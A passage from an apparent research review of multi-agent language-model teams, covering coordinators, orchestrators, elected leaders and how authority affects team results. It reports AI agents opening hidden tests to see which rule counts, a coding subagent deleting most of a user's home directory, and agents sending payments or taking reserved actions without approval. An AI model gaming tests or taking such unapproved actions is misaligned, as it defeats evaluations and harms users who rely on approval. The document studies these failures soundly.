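*Belief in Authority* compares the influence of formal position, such as judge or foreman, with that of expertise. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, an ordinary agent's agreement with its partner rose by 2 or 3 points over the first few turns if the partner had a formal position, and by 7 or 8 if it was some kind of expert. The paper concludes that expertise has more influence. But with DeepSeek R1 on the same texts, agreement rose by about 10 points for both, so the difference may be specific to GPT-4o.

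Whether a task allows compromise could explain more of the contrast. The medical team had to choose plan A or plan B, while a team ranking 15 items can always settle on an order between its members' rankings. Most of the benchmark questions also have one definite answer, and naming the expert helped on four of the five benchmarks. However, the benchmark teams used stronger models and prompts tuned to each benchmark, which could also explain their results.

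The studies also measure deference differently. Barkett counts any move towards the partner's rating as deference, whereas Pappu and colleagues count a compromise with the expert as a failure to defer. The clinician also spoke only once and couldn't back down, while the Moon experts had four rounds in which they could.

A direct test would let the Moon teams choose between two complete rankings and have the medical team choose a dose on a continuous scale. The prompt would describe the same agent as either "head of department" or "most accurate so far". If the form of the answer matters most, then under both labels the Moon teams should defer more than before and the medical team should defer less.

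This could matter for self-appointed coordinators because many of their directives leave no room for compromise. Agent_4 could only submit or wait, and one agent could only run an assigned test or leave it to another. By contrast, Agent_2's peers could have averaged its prediction of where the scores would peak with their own estimates. A coordinator without rank may therefore find it easier to direct its peers' actions than to settle questions of fact.

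## Whether a coordinator improves the group's results

Nearly all the evidence on whether coordinators help comes from experiments in which researchers appointed one before the run began. This evidence applies only indirectly to agents that appoint themselves. There is little direct evidence about those agents beyond the groundwater run, in which agent_2's team finished fourth of ten.

Appointed coordinators also differ widely in power. Some have only a title, while others assign all the work, carry all the messages or can reject what a teammate has written. Each power could help or hurt a team, so it makes sense to look at them separately, starting with the weakest.

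### A title with no power behind it

Destefanis and Aste predicted in advance that a named coordinator would help when two agents hold contradictory validation rules, because somebody has to arbitrate. Among four-agent teams that could use files freely, those with a coordinator passed the tests in 8 of 10 runs, and flat teams passed in 12 of 20. This difference could easily be chance. The flat runs came from two collections, with 5 of 10 passing in one and 7 of 10 in the other, and only the comparison with the first seemed to support the prediction.

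With eight agents, having a coordinator seemed to hurt results. In runs that forbade coordinating through files, all 20 flat teams passed, but only 6 of 10 teams with a coordinator did. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Destefanis and Aste then discovered that agents in many runs had opened the hidden tests, which show which of the two rules counts. They repeated the eight-agent runs with decoys in place of the tests and the reference solution:

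| Coordination through files | Flat teams that passed | Coordinator teams that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 20 of 30 (67%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Allowed | 26 of 31 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Required | 23 of 30 (77%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The apparent harm from having a coordinator disappeared when agents had no files, because the flat teams' success rate fell from 100% to 67% while the coordinator teams' rate barely changed. Destefanis and Aste therefore treat the earlier gap as an artefact of the agents' access to the tests.

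Across all three file policies, 76% of flat teams and 74% of coordinator teams passed. With about 90 runs of each type, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, but a coordinator could still help or hurt modestly.

The task is also an imperfect test of arbitration, because a coordinator can settle the dispute and still pick the rule that the hidden tests reject. The other agents didn't know about the title, so they had no reason to defer to it. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a title known only to its holder changes very little.

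Anthropic gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. One prompt set up a "CEO hierarchy" in which the whole team knew who was in charge, another told the agents to form teams, and a third specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad under all three.

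Anthropic doesn't give scores for each prompt, so there may have been a small effect. It is also hard to tell whether one way of organising the work is better when every game is bad. Anthropic says its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction, and a chief executive running on the same model presumably has the same poor taste.

The choice of model mattered much more. In swarms of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposals to add code to the shared version) and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. Newer models closed most of theirs. Some did so by hardly working together, with each agent mostly keeping to its own files and rarely interfering with the others' work.

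### Control of assignments and messages

An orchestrator has far more power than a named coordinator. Wang and colleagues tested one in some of their ten-agent teams, where it replaced the forum. They told the orchestrator in its prompt that its nine workers would do nothing until it assigned them work. It had to split the task among them, wait for their reports and decide what each should do next. The workers could report to the orchestrator but not contact each other.

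Wang and colleagues compared the arrangements on three tasks: the groundwater problem, a machine-learning problem and writing fast code for a graphics chip. Orchestrated teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents on all three, however many agents the budget allowed. These are the groundwater scores, which can exceed 100 for very strong answers:

| Arrangement | Agents used | Score |
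|---|---|---|
| One agent alone, average | 1 | 49.1 |
| Best of ten independent agents | 10 | 79.9 |
| One flat team of ten, average | 10 | 76.5 |
| Best of 100 independent agents | 100 | 89.3 |
| Best of ten flat teams | 100 | 109.0 |
| Best of ten orchestrated teams | 100 | 68.4 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the best orchestrated team scored below the average flat team. The gap is larger between the best teams of each kind, since the best of ten flat teams scored 109.0. Ten agents working alone also typically did better than the best of the ten orchestrated teams, which used ten times as many agents.

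Their explanation is that the orchestrator is a bottleneck, because workers wait for it and can share findings only through it. In the groundwater task, for example, nine workers can each submit once every two minutes, so a submission slot opens about every 13 seconds. If the orchestrator needs one minute to read a report and write the next assignment, it takes nine minutes to get round the whole team, and a worker assigned a single submission sits idle for most of that time. The orchestrator can keep everyone busy by assigning each worker four or five submissions at once, but then the workers carry on with old plans after a new result has made those plans pointless.

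Information can also spread slowly on a forum, but agents in a flat team keep working in the meantime, whereas a worker under an orchestrator has to stop when it finishes its assignment.

In the experiment, the orchestrated teams both gained a manager and lost their forum. The missing forum can't fully explain their worse results, because independent agents also had no forum and still did better. So having a manager must have made the workers less effective.

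Waiting is the obvious reason, but a narrower range of ideas is another plausible one. Only the best submission counts on these tasks, so a team benefits from trying very different approaches. Ten independent agents bring ten sets of ideas, while an orchestrated team mostly pursues one planner's ideas. Wang and colleagues' results don't show how much each factor contributed, or how an orchestrated team would do if it kept its forum.

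### Seeing finished work

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* also compared a central coordinator with less controlled arrangements, and the results suggest that what agents can see matters as much as who is in charge. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The four main protocols differ in who chooses each agent's role and what an agent sees before it starts:

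| Protocol | Who chooses an agent's role | What the agent sees first | Quality, pilot | Quality, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Agent 0 | Its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The agent itself | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The agent itself | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | not given |
| Shared | The agent itself | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 | not given |

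The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1 mini, and the larger test used sixteen on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the sequential protocol, the designer fixes the order of the agents, but each agent picks its own role and can decide to contribute nothing.

Another language model judged the quality of each solution. It gave 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use, and quality is the total divided by 16:

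Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16

In the larger test, the sequential teams earned about 14.0 of 16 points and the coordinated teams about 12.3, which is the paper's headline gain of 14%. The sequential teams also scored about 12% higher with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

The paper's other headline figure is the sequential protocol's 44% gain over the shared protocol, or full autonomy, in the pilot. The coordinator also beat the shared protocol there, by 27%, so the results don't show that teams generally do better without a coordinator. Agents in the shared protocol chose their roles simultaneously, without seeing what the others were doing on the current task, and often duplicated each other's roles. A coordinator prevents this by assigning different roles, while agents in the sequential protocol avoid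 it by looking at what the team has already done.

The coordinator's role was also rather limited. It planned once, before any work existed, and the other agents then worked in parallel, so it could not read their results and correct its plan. In a sequential team, the last agent could build on all the earlier work. Sequential teams may have scored better for this reason, and the lack of a coordinator may have had little to do with it.

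Sequential work is slower, because sixteen agents have to take turns, and it can also use more tokens. DeepSeek's coordinator left many agents out, and the paper's efficiency figures imply that the teams it led used roughly 28,000 tokens per task, compared with 47,000 for sequential teams. A user who cares about time or cost could reasonably prefer the coordinator despite the lower quality.

The scores call for some caution because they came from model judges and no people checked them. The paper acknowledges that model judges may favour longer answers, and a protocol that lets agents add to each other's work could plausibly produce longer answers.

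### Power to send work back

The power to reject work should be the coordinator's power most likely to improve quality. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated this power better than the other studies did. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A Researcher collected the material, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer wrote the report, and a Critic checked its claims. A Manager passed the work from one to the next.

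The agents wrote two reports on each laptop. In the flat version, the Manager could comment but was told in its prompt that it had no authority to reject work. In the hierarchical version, the Manager read everything after each step and could order an agent to revise, up to twice per report. The roles, tools and data were otherwise the same, and both reports on a laptop used the same random assignment of models to roles.

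Five models judged every report on a scale from 1 to 5. Flat teams averaged 4.72 on utility, which covers how useful and strategically deep the report is, and hierarchical teams averaged 4.62. Flat teams also scored about 0.09 points higher on clarity, though this result was less robust. Overall, the flat team's report won for 28 laptops and the hierarchical team's for 14, with one tie. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer.

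The Writer's first draft in a hierarchical team was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". After the Manager ordered a revision, the typical second draft kept 88% of the first, but it was slightly longer and had about two more hedging words per thousand. The final reports from hierarchical teams contained about 50% more hedging words than those from flat teams.

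So the Writer revised when ordered to, but didn't rethink its analysis. Only one of the 34 revisions came back unchanged, even though the Manager couldn't punish the Writer for ignoring the order. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the models comply with an authoritative instruction by committing themselves less.

This seems to describe the drafts accurately, but the harm to quality is less certain. The quality scores differ by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Two people compared the reports for 20 laptops without knowing which kind of team had produced each one, and they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices. One of them mostly preferred the flat reports and the other mostly the hierarchical ones. The added hedging might also be an improvement if the first draft was overconfident, and word counts can't be used to distinguish caution from evasion.

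It also isn't clear that authority caused the hedging. The flat teams never revised their reports, so the experiment compares revising under orders with not revising at all. A suggestion from a peer might have led to the same changes. Another experiment could help separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision by letting the Critic request revisions that the Writer was free to refuse.

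Reports that the Manager sent back for revision more often scored lower on clarity, by 0.14 points per revision order. But the Manager chose which work to send back, so weaker drafts probably received more orders. In the 11 runs where the Manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

The Manager also had few factual errors to catch, since 85 of the 86 reports restated every specification in the product listing correctly. It was left to judge matters such as strategic depth, on which it had no better information than the Writer.

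### Rules for when to intervene

The coordinator in *Leadership as Coordination Control* is a fixed set of rules, not an agent with its own view of the task. After each round of discussion, the rules determine whether the agents should explore further, revise their answers or stop. Three agents first answer a question independently. Every condition starts from these same answers, so any difference in the results comes from what happens afterwards.

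The paper tested rules based on three styles of human leadership. A transactional controller accepts answers that meet a criterion and sends the others back. A transformational controller gives the agents a shared goal but different lines of reasoning to explore. A situational controller reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and otherwise lets them finish.

Across three models and four kinds of question, controllers were compared 36 times with a simple majority vote on the first answers. Only two of the gains were statistically significant. Both came from Llama 4 Scout answering questions about social norms, where the situational controller reached 51.3% and the transformational one 48.3%. The vote got about 43%, as did a flat team that kept talking without a controller. Only the situational controller's 8-point gain over the flat team was statistically significant.

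A short calculation shows why gains are so rare. Let p be the share of questions on which the first majority is right, r the share of wrong majorities that discussion repairs, and b the share of right majorities that it spoils. The final accuracy is

p·(1 − b) + (1 − p)·r

On the social questions, the first majority was right about 43% of the time. The situational controller corrected 28.5% of the wrong majorities, or about 16% of all questions. Accuracy rose by less than 9 points, so the discussion must also have turned a right majority wrong on nearly 8% of all questions. On a set of questions about the most likely explanation for an event, GPT-OSS 120B's first majority was already right 92.3% of the time. The same controller corrected 13% of the errors, or only 1% of all questions, and turned about as many right majorities wrong.

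A coordinator that reopens discussions can therefore improve results much only when the team is often wrong but can find the right answer with some direction. Even then, timing matters, since a controller that used the same actions according to an arbitrary rule repaired no more errors than majority voting.

The positive result comes from only one of twelve combinations of model and question type, and the paper presents its explanation for that result as a hypothesis. The lack of benefit elsewhere is much better supported. In most combinations, the controllers that explored more used more tokens to reach the same accuracy.

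### Where coordinators have helped

Earlier evidence was more favourable to leaders. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024) reported a gain of 9.76% from appointing a leader on simulated household tasks. That result is mostly of historical interest now because the models were much weaker. Agents that lose track of their goal or keep interrupting each other have more to gain from a leader than agents that can organise a forum themselves.

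*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for central coordination. It compared single agents with several kinds of team. On a financial analysis benchmark, centrally coordinated teams scored about 81% higher than a single agent. The work suits a team because different agents can look into revenue, costs and market conditions at the same time, and one agent then has to combine their findings.

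However, most of that gain came from having a team at all. Teams of peers without a coordinator scored about 75% higher than a single agent on the same benchmark, so the coordinator added only a few percent more. When the agents had to find information on the web, peers did better than coordinated teams. On a planning task in which every step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

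Agachan and colleagues cite another favourable result, from *OrgAgent* (2026), a system with separate layers for governing, carrying out and checking the work. It outperformed a flat arrangement on reading comprehension and on questions that require combining several facts. They contrast this result with a 2025 study by Muralidharan, Kwak and An, in which flat teams did better on commonsense and social reasoning.

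Liu's experiment with software bugs also favours having a coordinator, since GPT-5 mini fixed more bugs under a Claude Sonnet manager than alone. But Sonnet alone did almost as well as the pair, and GPT-5 mini gained nothing from being managed by a copy of itself. The benefit seems to have come from using Sonnet as the manager rather than from having a manager.

### What separates gains from losses

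Agachan and colleagues propose that a manager helps when it can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. This fits their own results and the contrast they draw between *OrgAgent* and the flat teams. But if it means that coordinators do better on tasks with checkable answers, it doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' results. All three of the tasks Wang and colleagues used had an automatic judge, and the orchestrated teams did badly on every one.

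The difference is probably because the workers could use the judge themselves. A groundwater agent could submit its answer and get a score, so it didn't need a manager to evaluate it. A coordinator should be more useful as a checker when it has something the worker lacks, such as a test the worker can't run or facts from another part of the project.

A coordinator should also help more with dividing the work when agents can't see what the others are doing, for instance because each has confidential data or because reading everyone's posts would take too long. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a coordinator helped agents that couldn't see each other's current work, but this setup did worse than a protocol in which they could. A team with a busy forum already has much of the information that a coordinator would otherwise provide.

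Whether a coordinator helps also depends on how finely the work divides. Financial analysis splits into a few large pieces, so an orchestrator can assign them once and wait. The groundwater search consists of thousands of small steps, and a single planner can't keep up unless it gives the workers much more freedom. When each step depends on the last, there may be no separate pieces to assign.

None of these studies varied such features one at a time, and they used different models, tasks and measures of success, so this explanation is reasonable but could be wrong. If it is right, giving Wang and colleagues' orchestrated workers a forum, and permission to keep working when they have no assignment, should remove most of their disadvantage. If those teams still did much worse than flat ones, the orchestrator's decisions would be a more likely cause than the bottleneck.

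### What carries over to self-appointed coordinators

The bottleneck result is the least applicable here. Agent_2 posted its orders on a forum everyone could read. Its teammates could share results and keep submitting without asking it, so it could slow them down only by telling them to wait.

The coordinator put a teammate on hold once, and agent_4 made about 13 fewer submissions during those fifty minutes. The hold may still have been worthwhile, since many of those submissions might have been duplicates. But delays of this kind also hurt the orchestrated teams, and they would grow if a self-appointed coordinator put several teammates on hold or insisted on approving each step.

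The evidence on sending work back probably carries over better to self-appointed coordinators. The Manager in Agachan and colleagues' experiment had no sanctions and could influence the Writer only through words, which a self-appointed coordinator can also use. If it tells peers to revise their work without giving them a test result or a new fact, they may well comply by hedging and padding. However, they might find its messages easier to ignore because it lacks the backing of the system's designer.

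Timing is the biggest difference between appointed and self-appointed coordinators. An appointed coordinator has its role from the start, whether or not the team needs one. Agent_2 took over after an hour and a half, just after a breakthrough, when there was a promising region to search and an obvious way to divide it. If agents usually step in only at such moments, experiments with appointed coordinators will underestimate how much self-appointed ones help. The situational controller's one success weakly supports this, since it did better by intervening in response to the state of the team.

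But agents may also take charge at the wrong moment, or carry on after the need has passed, and nobody has measured how often. Comparing the scores of teams with and without self-appointed leaders wouldn't show whether the leadership helps. A breakthrough can both raise a team's score and prompt an agent to organise the others, so led teams could score higher even if the leadership had no effect.

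In a fairer comparison, researchers would wait until a flat team makes a breakthrough and then decide at random whether to appoint one of its members as coordinator. They would make the appointment in a forum post that everyone can read, and the agents would keep the forum and remain free to submit. The coordinator would still be appointed, but would take charge at the same stage as agent_2 did and with roughly the same powers.

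## Whether the right agent ends up in charge

Even when a team would benefit from a leader, the agent that takes charge may not be the best at the task. How much this matters depends on how widely the agents differ in ability and how the team would decide without a leader.

### When following a leader beats voting

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and cannot check their answers. One agent is right 80% of the time, the other four are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The team can take a majority vote or adopt the answer of whichever agent has taken charge.

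When the best agent is right, the majority is right if at least two of the other four are, which happens 82.1% of the time. When the best agent is wrong, at least three of the other four have to be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. The vote is therefore right with probability

0.8 × 0.821 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.752

The best agent does better than this alone, at 80%, but a leader picked at random is right only 64% of the time. If q is the probability that the best agent takes charge, following the leader beats voting when

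0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.752

This gives q > 0.76, so the best agent must lead in more than about 76% of cases. If the other four are equally likely to lead, the best agent must be more than 12 times as likely to lead as any one of them.

A team that knew each agent's accuracy could do slightly better still by following the best agent unless all four others disagreed with it. That rule is right 80.5% of the time, so nearly all the benefit comes from knowing which agent to follow.

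The model assumes that a weak leader harms the team only through its own lower accuracy, which favors leaders. If a weak leader also wasted its teammates' time, and the team was then right only 40% of the time, the threshold would rise from 76% to 88%.

The model also doesn't fit tasks whose answers can be tested automatically, such as the groundwater search. In 99.5% of cases, at least one of the five agents is right, so a team that could test its answers wouldn't need a vote or a leader to choose one.

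### When agents make the same mistakes

Voting works because independent errors tend to cancel out. Copies of one model often make the same choice, so they probably share many errors.

Suppose that on some questions the four ordinary agents all give the same answer, and that this answer is still right 60% of the time. On those questions they outvote the best agent whenever it disagrees, so the vote is only as accurate as a single ordinary agent.

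| Share of questions on which the four answer as one | Vote is right | Best agent must lead in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.2% | 76% of cases |
| 25% | 71.4% | 57% |
| 50% | 67.6% | 38% |
| 75% | 63.8% | 19% |

In the last row, even a leader picked at random does slightly better than the vote, because a random pick selects the best of the five agents 20% of the time.

This assumes that the best agent doesn't make the errors its teammates share, for instance because it has found something they haven't seen. If all five agents instead fail on the same tenth of the questions, but their overall accuracy stays at 80% and 60%, they must be right more often on the remaining questions, where voting works well. The vote's overall accuracy then rises to 77%, and the threshold rises to 85%. Shared errors are therefore a reason to follow a leader only if the leader doesn't make them too.

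### Giving the chair to the top scorer

*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) tested what happens when authority moves between agents of different ability. Each team had a chair that received the task, called on the other agents and submitted the final answer. The chair's authority was formal and passed to another agent by a fixed rule, so no agent could take the position for itself.

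In the mixed teams, the role that gathered the information or wrote the final output ran on a stronger model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), and the other roles, including the first chair, ran on a weaker one (Qwen3-30B-A3B). Between batches of training tasks, the agents improved their own written instructions or memories, while the models stayed the same.

In a condition called competition, the agents saw scores comparing their contributions, and after each batch the role with the highest score became chair. If two roles tied for first, the current chair stayed. With SkillOpt and Meta-Team, two of the three learning methods, a role's score was the team's success rate on the tasks that role took part in. With the third, MemRL, it was the average value of the role's stored memories, and a memory's value rose when a task that used it succeeded.

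The table shows the mixed teams whose chair changed because of a success rate. GAIA's questions require web research, and OfficeQA Pro's are numerical questions about documents. The agents in the comparison teams learned in the same way, but they had a fixed chair and took no notes on each other.

| Benchmark and method | New chair | Its score | Runner-up's score | Result with competition | Comparison team |
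|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, SkillOpt | Strong searcher | 56% of 16 tasks | 50% of 20 | 74.2% | 51.7% |
| GAIA, Meta-Team | Strong searcher | 69% of 16 | 65% of 17 | 63.3% | 51.7% |
| OfficeQA Pro, SkillOpt | Weak calculator, then weak answer writer | 38% of 13, then 100% of 2 | 35% of 20, then 38% of 13 | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| OfficeQA Pro, Meta-Team | Weak calculator | 14% of 14 | 13% of 15 | 14.5% | 18.8% |

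Hwang and colleagues conclude that competition helps when it promotes a capable agent and hurts when it promotes a weak one. The pattern in the table fits this, but the scores were a poor guide to which agent was capable. On GAIA with SkillOpt, the searcher succeeded in 9 of 16 tasks. With one fewer success, it would have tied with the runner-up, and the weak planner would have remained chair.

With Meta-Team, the searcher and the runner-up had the same 11 successes, and the searcher became chair because it had sat out one of the tasks that the team failed. This was one of the best promotions. The same accident led to one of the worst, when the weak calculator became chair on OfficeQA Pro with two successes in 14 tasks against the runner-up's two in 15.

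The strong model became chair in only two of the nine mixed teams under competition, three of which ran on each benchmark. Picking a role at random from each starting team would have made it chair about 2.5 times on average. Across all the competition runs, including those in which every agent had the same model, five of the 12 changes decided by success rates were based on three or fewer tasks. On GAIA, the agent that handles files became chair three times, although it took part in at most 9% of sessions.

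A better test of ability would have each agent answer the same questions alone. With 20 questions and the five agents in the model above, choosing the top scorer, with ties broken at random, would find the best agent about 77% of the time, only slightly above the threshold for beating a vote.

### What the change of chair did

The drop on OfficeQA Pro from 21.5% to 15.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The first chair was also weak, so the team didn't lose a strong leader. A SkillOpt team in another condition, conformity, kept its chair throughout and did even worse, at 8.6%. Competition also changed how much the agents shared with each other. The drop is about 12 of 186 attempts, and Hwang and colleagues ran the learning process only once per condition.

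Two further GAIA teams are a better example of a bad handover. Both had a strong planner and a strong searcher, but with Meta-Team, the planner lost the lead to the weak file-handling agent through competition. These teams scored 44.2% and 49.2%, while their comparison teams scored 56.7% and 58.3%.

The gain on GAIA also needs explaining, because the new chair, the searcher, was the team's best agent and mostly did the work itself, hardly directing anybody. Under the weak planner, before any learning, the team made about 47 model calls per session, many of them to pass work to the searcher. Once the searcher took the chair under SkillOpt, the team made about 19 calls per session, and an average of 1.4 agents took part.

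Simply putting the strong model in charge helped much less. Before any learning, a team with a strong planner and a weak searcher scored 28.3%, while a team with a weak planner and a strong searcher scored 48.3%. With both strong, the score was 52.5%. The team needed a strong searcher, and changing which agent was in charge removed a weak agent that was hindering the team.

A team with a weak enough chair can lose almost all the benefit of a strong member. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the weak model with a much smaller one, the mixed team scored 3.3% on GAIA, although the strong model alone scored 51.7%. In 61 of 120 sessions, the chair never submitted an answer. When agents competed for the chair using the learning method MemRL, the strong searcher eventually won it, and that team reached 65.8%. With the other two learning methods, weak agents kept the chair, and the teams scored 3.3%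 and 0%.

However, the strongest agent doesn't always have to lead. On LoCoBench, a benchmark for understanding large codebases, the weak planner kept its role in all three mixed teams under competition. These teams scored between 82.5% and 86.5%, while the strong model working and learning alone scored about 75 to 77%. Weak agents read the code and a strong one wrote the solution, which halved the number of sessions that ran out of time. A self-appointed coordinator could plausibly help in the same way without being the best at the task, if it leaves the hard part to the strongest agent.

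Some of these results may be due to computing limits rather than how the teams worked. Each session had a 15-minute limit and shared hardware with other sessions, so a team with more active agents could run more slowly and fail because it ran out of time.

### Electing a leader

A team could also let its members elect a leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a shared resource, such as fish in a lake. In each of up to six rounds, agents privately decided how much to take. What remained then grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum. With eight agents, a full stock of 100 units and a growth factor of 2, each agent can take 6.25 units and the remaining 50 will double back to 100.

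All the agents ran on the same model, so they did not differ in ability. Potential leaders were prompted to hold different values. An altruistic leader put the group first, a prosocial one cared about both the group and itself, an individualistic one mainly wanted its own share, and a competitive one wanted to do better than the others. In the elections, four candidates published their plans and the other agents voted. The plan with the most votes guided the group for that round, but the leader could not force anyone to follow it.

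These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompts asked agents to be truthful. Welfare is the total amount that the group harvested.

| Leadership | Welfare | Rounds survived (of 6) | Groups that survived to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Fixed, average of four types | 167.2 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Elected, average of three groups | 178.6 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 90% |
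| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0% |

Across all their models and settings, Faulkner and colleagues found that groups with elections had 55.4% more welfare than groups without leaders and 16.7% more than groups with fixed leaders. But the average for fixed leaders includes both good and bad ones, so the second figure is equivalent to comparing elections with picking a leader at random. With GPT-4o, a designer who knew to appoint a prosocial leader did better than elections.

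The voters may not have caused this shortfall. In groups with one candidate of each type, they strongly favoured the prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave the competitive one no votes. But losing candidates stayed in the group, and the competitive one still took 11.5 units per round, almost twice the sustainable amount. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader had no such member. Similarly, a fixed competitive leader took about 35 units per round itself, so the bad results under it come partly from the amount it took and not only from how it led.

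Elections may also work less well when candidates can lie. When the prompts allowed deception, welfare in the group with the most self-interested candidates fell from 170.7 to 121.9, close to the result without a leader. Welfare in the other two election groups rose slightly. The size of the drop is uncertain because each condition had only ten runs. Still, the drop gives some reason to doubt that voters can always judge a leader by its plan.

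A candidate's plan for sharing fish gives voters some evidence of what the candidate wants, but ability is harder to judge from a plan because a weak agent can write a confident one. The leader-election task in *AgentsNet* doesn't test whether agents can recognize ability. Any single leader counts as a success, so a rule such as "the first name in the alphabet leads" would get a perfect score. All the agents were also copies of one model.

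Even agreeing on a leader was difficult for some models from 2024 and 2025. In networks of 4 to 16 agents that could only talk to their neighbours, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Haiku only 19%. Performance fell to nearly zero in networks of 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the transcripts, agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them and sometimes failed to question mistakes. This would help a team agree on a leader quickly, but would also help a poor candidate that announced itself first.

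### Voting for one's own label

Factors unrelated to ability can also influence voters. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of agents from up to five model families to elect a leader. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. A candidate needed at least 75% of the votes to win, and the group failed if nobody had won after 20 rounds. No agent gained anything from having a leader of its own model family.

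Del Giudice and colleagues labeled each agent with its model family in some groups but not in others. They looked for clusters of agents that adopted each other's votes, then scored how closely the clusters matched the families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In groups of nine, the score was at most 0.08 without labels and between 0.43 and 0.53 with them.

The agents seem to have followed the labels rather than recognising agents from their own model family. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the clusters matched the shuffled labels better than the real families. The effect also appeared when the labels were colours such as teal and coral, so it doesn't depend on any model's reputation.

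In a group of nine, a candidate needs seven votes, so three loyal voters can block everyone else's candidate. Labelled groups took about 40% more rounds to decide and generated 76 to 86% more tokens. Their success rate was 4% lower in groups of nine and about 15% lower in groups of 25. A simple majority rule would probably reduce the delays, but it might also let the largest family elect its own candidate.

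One version of the experiment comes closer to testing whether the group chose its leader well. The agents discussed difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's. Groups that saw the labels were right 9 to 11% less often. They may have elected worse leaders, or more of them may have failed to agree on a leader in time, which would also lower the score. The reported success rates don't separate these causes.

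These were formal votes, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to a self-appointed coordinator. If labels affect whose orders agents follow as well as whose votes they copy, a coordinator in a mixed team would find it easier to direct agents from its own family. Hiding the labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, would remove that advantage without hiding which agent has done the best work.

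### Whether willing leaders are able ones

None of these four studies measures whether the agents most willing to lead are also the most able. Hwang and colleagues reassigned the role of chair according to score, so willingness played no part. Faulkner and colleagues chose the candidates themselves. Agents in *AgentsNet* can put themselves forward, but they are all equally able. Del Giudice and colleagues used models that may well differ in ability, but they analysed who sided with whom, not whether the winners were the most accurate.

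We might expect some connection between an agent's ability and its authority. Stronger models had more influence in the naming games described earlier, although those games had no wrong answers, so a model could not err by holding firm. An agent may also take charge because it is confident or was the first to read an important post, and neither guarantees that it is the best member of the team.

A weak connection between ability and taking charge might not be enough. With independent errors, the best agent in the five-agent model had to be more than 12 times as likely to take charge as each of the others. If the four ordinary agents answered as a single agent on half of the questions, the best agent would need to be only about 2.4 times as likely. A researcher would therefore have to measure both how often teammates make the same mistakes and how often the best one leads.

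Testing this on self-appointed leaders would be expensive because they are rare. If the best agent really takes charge in 90% of the runs that have a leader, it would take about 50 such runs to show that the rate is above 76%. On the groundwater task, one run in twenty had a self-appointed leader. At that rate, getting 50 would take about 1,000 runs, or roughly $90,000 for teams of five.

A much easier first step would be to give a mixed group of models a set of questions and, before each one, privately ask every agent to volunteer or decline to decide for the group. The experimenter could then compare the accuracy of the volunteers with that of the rest. An agent that volunteers when asked might never take charge unprompted, so the experimenter would also need to check the result in a real team. If the volunteers were no more accurate than the others, a team would have good reason to ignore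 self-appointed leaders on questions whose answers it can't check, and to vote or choose a leader by past results instead.

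## When a coordinator exceeds what the user allowed, and what limits it

A coordinator can lead other agents to do something the user did not allow, even if it is the best member of its team. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of an agent that received a goal without its limits.

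A team can cause this kind of harm and still score well. Suppose a user asks a team to prepare a batch of payments and wait for approval before sending them. If the team prepares the batch and sends it without waiting for approval, it still gets full marks on a test that checks only whether the batch was prepared.

The risk should be greater when one agent assigns all the work, because the others may see only the coordinator's version of the user's request. If the coordinator shortens "prepare the payments, but send nothing until I approve" to "handle the payments", the other agents may not know that they need the user's approval before sending anything.

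### Reserved actions under a supervisor

Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task has about four required steps and about three reserved actions, which the user wants to approve first, such as paying a vendor or faxing a letter. Almost all the reserved actions are irreversible. The agents have the tools for both the required steps and the reserved actions from the start, and nobody attacks the system or tries to trick the agents.

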